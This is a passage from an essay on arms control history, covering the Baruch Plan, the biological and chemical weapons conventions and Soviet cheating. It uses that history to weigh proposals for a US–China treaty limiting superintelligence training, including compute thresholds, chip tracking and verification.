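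Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) list the differences that critics of the nuclear analogy usually mention, such as AI's private developers, its many civilian uses and the lack of an event like Hiroshima, and add several others. More people can enter the field of AI than could enter atomic research. States can detect nuclear tests from outside and control the nuclear supply chain without much harm to industry, but they have fewer such opportunities with AI. A country that can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, while more capable AI may continue to bring military advantages.

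Most of these differences make a prohibition harder than it was in 1946. A country that forgoes AI gives up more income, and a country that cheats may gain a lead that keeps growing. But Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than the Americans and Soviets had, which would make a prohibition easier. The continuing dispute over American chip exports to China is a reason to doubt that this helps much with AI.

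### What each view can take from 1946

Supporters of the consensus-first view can cite the Baruch Plan as proof that ambition fails. The Americans asked the Soviets to accept foreign ownership of their mines and plants and to give up their veto over punishment, and they got no treaty. The 1963 agreements required much less, and both sides signed them.

People who favor prohibiting the greatest danger first can argue that the chance to prohibit a weapon is lost once a rival catches up. The world had fewer than twenty atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, asks, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?"

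If any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan, its failure proves neither claim. A more modest prohibition would still have faced a Soviet leader determined to build a bomb and an American government determined to keep its own. The foreign ministers began modestly in December 1945 by agreeing to create a commission to study the problem, and that agreement did not bring them closer on the bomb. Baruch's ambition did some damage, because the fight over the veto used up goodwill on a point of little practical value. But there is no good reason to think that a less ambitious plan would have produced a treaty.

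The dates weaken the claim about a closing chance, because the talks were deadlocked by the end of 1946, almost three years before the Soviet test. If there was ever a real opportunity, it probably came before Hiroshima. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the bomb project and start negotiating. Roosevelt suspected that Bohr was a security risk, and Churchill thought he was close to committing a crime. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have responded any better then. Even so, Bohr's idea is the closest parallel to the campaign against superintelligence, whose supporters want it prohibited before anyone has built it.

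A rival that has caught up can also be easier to bargain with. Zaidi and Dafoe list rough military equality among the conditions that might have allowed agreement, because each side could then give up something similar. When the superpowers froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972, both had large arsenals. The Soviet test made it harder to prevent an arms race, but it may have helped the two sides agree on limits later.

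### Stages in the proposed agreement on superintelligence

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is as ambitious in its field as the Baruch Plan was. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which other powers could join later. The council would oversee a ban on training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used an estimated four times as much computation for its R1 model.

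To enforce these thresholds, governments would track new AI chips, find existing ones and move them into monitored facilities. Any cluster of more than sixteen H100-type chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in such a facility. Governments would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify, because better methods would otherwise make up for the limits on computation. Scher and colleagues think this ban can be policed partly through interviews and whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

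Their Appendix C describes a six-stage route to the treaty as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

1. The two governments issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and developing methods of verification.
2. They set up secure channels, announce large training runs in advance and tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems. These confidential reports include the locations and capacities of data centres.
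3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on its social and political risks.
6. Countries put the solutions into practice and develop superintelligence safely.

This path avoids part of the problem of 1946. Both countries already have advanced AI, so neither is asking the other to give up a technology that only one of them has. They would disclose the same kinds of information at the same time and test the verification before relying on it. Data centres are also harder to hide than uranium deposits, so the reports might reveal less new information.

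The order is still closer to Baruch's than to Gromyko's. Both sides disclose their data centres in stage two, but the limits on training do not take effect until stage four. Until then, either government could leave with better knowledge of its rival's facilities, which would be useful for sabotage or an attack, and with whatever its own developers had built in the meantime. Equal disclosures may also benefit one side more. A country that is behind would reveal how far behind it is, much as Wallace feared for the Soviets, and the leader could use the time to increase its advantage. The limits would then stop the leader from extending its lead and the other country from catching up. China would be hard to persuade if Salib is right that it will refuse to be locked into second place.

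The draft treaty is stronger on what happens if a party leaves after stage four. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The others could still act against it if it then pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They therefore mention stronger options, including switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, and moving important facilities to third countries. The last idea resembles the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to distribute atomic plants so that no country would gain too much if the agreement broke down. None of these measures would protect a country during the first three stages, when no treaty would yet be in place.

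Appendix C has no timetable, and the lack of one was also the main Soviet complaint about American bomb-making. Delay would matter more for AI because developers need less computation each year to reach a given ability. The governments would have to lower the threshold as they negotiated, or the treaty would permit systems that it was meant to prevent. They could reduce both this problem and the imbalance in the early stages by agreeing to a temporary cap on training when they first exchange data-centre locations. Inspections would not have started by then, so the cap would have to rely on what each side could check from outside.

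## Whether a prohibition can come before verification: the Biological Weapons Convention and Maas's work

A temporary cap of that kind would be a prohibition without inspectors, similar to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention bans all biological weapons, but its members have never agreed on how to verify compliance. Most appear to have complied anyway, but the Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty, went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

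### Why biological weapons came first

Under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states promised not to use chemical or biological weapons in war, but they could still make and store them. In the 1960s diplomats discussed both kinds together until Britain proposed, in August 1968, to deal with biological weapons first. Armies had used gas on a huge scale in the First World War and some still kept it as a deterrent, so they were unlikely to give it up without strict verification, but hardly anyone relied on biological weapons. British officials conceded that inspectors could not reliably tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, but they still thought a ban was worth having. The Soviet Union objected that banning one kind would make the other look legitimate. It had made a similar objection to a partial test ban in 1962.

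President Nixon made the British proposal far easier to accept. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did, and would limit its research to defence. Officials who reviewed the American programme that year had concluded that the weapons had little military use. Germs take days to disable anyone, the wind may carry them the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

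The officials thought germs were dangerous. In trials in the Pacific during the 1960s, American forces had infected test animals across a large area of ocean. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, saw this as a reason to stop developing biological weapons, because a country that already had the most powerful weapons gained nothing by perfecting a cheap one that poorer countries could copy.

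Moscow dropped its objection in March 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. By then the negotiators had weakened it. Britain's draft would have let the United Nations Secretary-General investigate reports of an attack. Under the final text, governments take their complaints to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an inquiry into itself. The convention also defines what it bans by purpose. States may keep dangerous microbes only in types and amounts they can justify for peaceful or protective work. This wording lets the ban cover microbes that nobody had thought of in 1972, but an inspector would have to judge what the owner of a sample intended to do with it.

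### Sverdlovsk

In 1973 the Soviet leadership began setting up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug company. Biopreparat and the army's institutes employed tens of thousands of people, who turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat.

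American officials suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it. Some independent scientists, including Meselson, found the story about the meat plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, and a team led by Meselson then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled assuming that the Americans were secretly doing the same work. Without inspections, Washington could not prove that the Soviets were cheating or that its own program had ended.

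It is unclear how much the treaty contributed to the Soviet Union's expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme already existed, and the Soviets might well have expanded it anyway. They also consistently refused foreign inspectors, so the choice in 1972 was between an unverified ban and none. The United States gave up very little by signing, because it had already renounced the weapons.

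### Fifty years of trying to add inspections

From 1995 the parties tried to add verification to the convention by negotiating a protocol under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits and submit to investigations when another party raised a suspicion. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would catch few cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between verification and secrecy.

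Daley attributes the failure partly to ordinary politics, including quarrels over export controls, but thinks the physical nature of the technology made the politics harder. A missile silo is large and immobile and has one use, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. The factory around the fermenter may also use valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

The parties set up a working group in 2022 to try again. It covers seven topics, from scientific advice to verification, and decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that by late August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, to 93.5 per cent of the text of the group's draft report. But delegates can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph until they have accepted the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions,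 and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that exporting and importing countries also remained far apart on the control of biological materials.

The group's last scheduled session, a five-day meeting, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the delegates by video that AI was making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Even an agreement would not bring inspectors.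 In August, 54 years after governments signed the ban, much of what the delegates were still settling on verification was a list of subjects that later discussions might cover. A conference in 2027 still has to consider the group's recommendations.

### The chemical convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention obliged states to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, but they took another 21 years to ban these as comprehensively as biological ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, provides for inspections, unlike the 1972 treaty. Governments declare their stocks and relevant factories to an organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors visit the sites. Any party can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, although none has done so. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, a total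 of about 72,000 tonnes.

Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of them, whereas a biologist can regrow a biological agent from a vial. Most chemical weapons are made from ingredients that inspectors can list and track. Politics also mattered, since Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections in 1987 and Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s had shown that the danger was real. Chemical companies let negotiators rehearse inspections at their plants and helped write rules that protected trade secrets.

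Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have not stopped all cheating. Syria joined in 2013, handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and went on using gas. But in 2020 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons named the Syrian air force as responsible for attacks made three years earlier, whereas an official admission about the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk took thirteen years.

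### Two readings of one treaty

The 1972 convention is encouraging for someone who wants to ban the greatest dangers first. Governments outlawed weapons that could kill on a vast scale without waiting for a way to verify compliance, and they still have none. CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) hold in *Trust but Quantify* that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance, but if that were strictly true, the convention should have achieved nothing.

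A supporter of starting with consensus can answer that the ban was possible only because the United States had already decided it could do without biological weapons. Many other governments may have avoided them for the same military reasons, in which case their restraint owed more to those reasons than to the treaty.

The consensus reading doesn't account for the Soviet Union, which signed the convention without sharing the consensus. Outsiders could not tell whether a government had lost interest in germ weapons or was only pretending. An unverified ban is therefore least effective against the states that most want the weapon. An unverified ban on advanced AI would probably have the same weakness, because neither Washington nor Beijing regards the technology as useless.

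### Maas on norms, experts and accidents

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, has studied how often states hold back from powerful technologies. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (2019), he draws three lessons from nuclear weapons.

Maas argues that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states build them into institutions. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) links this restraint to the stigma that the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped to attach to the bomb. International inspections of civilian nuclear plants also helped, as did the United States, which protected some allies with its own arsenal and pressed others, such as South Korea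 and Taiwan, to abandon their programmes. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is a clearer test of a norm on its own, and the norm did not stop the Soviet Union from developing biological weapons.

Maas also argues that organised communities of experts can start the process of arms control. The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the 1972 treaty on missile defences to American strategists who, from the late 1950s, developed the idea that such defences would speed up the arms race. Some of them put the argument to Soviet scientists at private conferences years before their governments negotiated. Daley gives an example from verification, in which an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the comprehensive test ban treaty.

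AI also has a community of worried experts, but it has achieved less so far. Kalish, in *Existential Risk*, studied AI safety researchers and advocates in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. They had many of the attributes of the earlier communities, but competition between the two powers kept them from gaining lasting influence. Experts can have a workable design ready for leaders who want one, as the test-ban negotiators did in 1963, but they seem much less able to persuade leaders to want one.

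Maas's remaining lesson concerns accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for a failure to be expected in any complicated and tightly linked system, because small faults combine faster than operators can understand them. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a training exercise as a real Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight on clouds as missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false. Maas concludes that many military uses of AI will remain prone to such accidents, so assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. People caught both of these errors, but they had minutes to do so, and armies want AI partly because it acts faster than that.

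These lessons are about whether arms control can work, so any conclusion about order is an inference. Norms take decades to form, which is a reason to declare a prohibition early, even an imperfect one. Technical experts also need years to work out verification, so they should start before anyone agrees on what to ban. If Maas is right about accidents, a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, such as the one Bessent reported in November 2026, is a weak agreement to stop at, however easy it was to reach.

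### The weapons nobody built

In a 2022 essay, Maas argued that restraint is more common than it looks. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but projects that governments cancelled are mostly forgotten. When historians do find one, they tend to assume the technology would never have worked.

Maas's examples include a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but that was never built. It would have been roughly 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust", even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed.

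The list corrects a real bias, but neither it nor the four arms control episodes can provide a success rate. Fear of the consequences or respect for a treaty stopped some projects, while cost, office politics or bad luck stopped others. Only the first group provides much evidence about whether states could agree to forgo AI.

Maas was cautious about applying this to AI. AI lacks several features that made earlier projects easier to drop: a long and uncertain road to the final product with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and strong public aversion. It also lacks many of the features that helped states agree on bans. At the time, he held only that restraint for AI deserved study as a fallback, not that it was warranted. The essay implies that a formal prohibition need not be the first step. Nixon gave up germ weapons more than two years before the Biological Weapons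 Convention, and there was never a treaty on death dust.

Maas's more recent work is about what a prohibition should cover. According to Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), which summarises Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), Maas is sceptical of banning AI techniques because most have both harmful and harmless uses. Red lines have a better record but are hard to specify, and the one that seems to be gaining support keeps AI out of nuclear command. Maas proposes focusing on capabilities, and sees a role for small, like-minded groups in settling norms before wider institutions take them up.

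That last idea is close to starting with consensus, and Chesterman worries it may take longer than the world has. He thinks major changes in international institutions generally need a crisis, and that the most serious omission today is the lack of red lines against AI that nobody could control or contain.

Maas's December 2025 article, *Treaty-Following AI*, takes a different approach to verification. States may not want to accept the monitoring that an AI agreement requires, so they could instead build AI agents that follow orders except those that would breach a chosen treaty. This would ease the monitoring problem, but each government would need some way of knowing that its rival's agents were built to refuse such orders.

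### Declaring a training run

Daley works through an example of what verification of AI might involve. The United States and China would agree to allow training runs above a set amount of computation only if they were declared in advance and monitored. Both countries could continue developing AI, but each would have warning of what the other was doing. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access where the figures did not match.

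A large training run would leave plenty of evidence before the model is finished, because it takes thousands of advanced chips along with power, cooling and a great deal of networking equipment.

The same evidence also reveals sensitive information. To confirm that a run stayed under the threshold, monitors might need to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. From that they could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of bare computing totals shows the pace of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

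Some doubt would remain no matter how much the two sides revealed. A government might hide a cluster or split a training run among several companies or countries. Better algorithms would weaken this threshold, as they would any other. Models can also gain abilities after training, when users give them more computation to reason with.

Daley worries most that these problems reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts what it reveals, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis may make this worse because it extracts more secrets from the same data.

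Cryptography might make verification less intrusive. An article in Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without showing the data. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in this way for six narrow verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that a whole system would withstand a hostile state. nacicankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that work on building working demonstrations is still at an early stage and short of people and money.

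Daley therefore wants technical experts to start jointly testing methods before governments fix their negotiating positions. The scheme also depends on neither side expecting a lead in AI to be decisive. A country that was ahead and did expect this would have little reason to warn its rival.

### The objection that nobody can count AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, and that AI offers nothing to count. The same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to cheat. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own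 companies ignored the rules, as the Soviet Union ignored many of its commitments. In their view, China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind. They recommend instead denying China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors could not police what people do with a finished model. But Daley's scheme and the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would have inspectors look at chips and large training runs, which are physical and fairly conspicuous. Dodge and Hochberg also rely on chips being traceable, since export controls work only if someone can keep track of them. They admit that the present controls leak badly, with chips reaching China under false declarations and Chinese customers renting them abroad. Leaks on that scale would also undermine a treaty, although Chinese officials would at least have agreed to help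 find the chips.

The Soviet record only partly supports the argument that rivals will cheat on arms control agreements. While its Biopreparat program was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, the Soviet government destroyed 1,846 missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, with Americans watching. Inspections under the 1987 treaty ended in 2001, and in 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Expecting a rival to cheat is a good reason to insist on inspections before accepting a prohibition, but a weaker reason to refuse every agreement.

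Their point about Germany between the wars is harder to answer. The other powers knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did almost nothing. Daley would have the parties agree on penalties in advance, from extra inspections to the loss of access to each other's markets. Daley would also require monitoring during a training run, because a warning is too late once a developer has trained and copied a model. Neither measure guarantees that a government would act on what its inspectors found.
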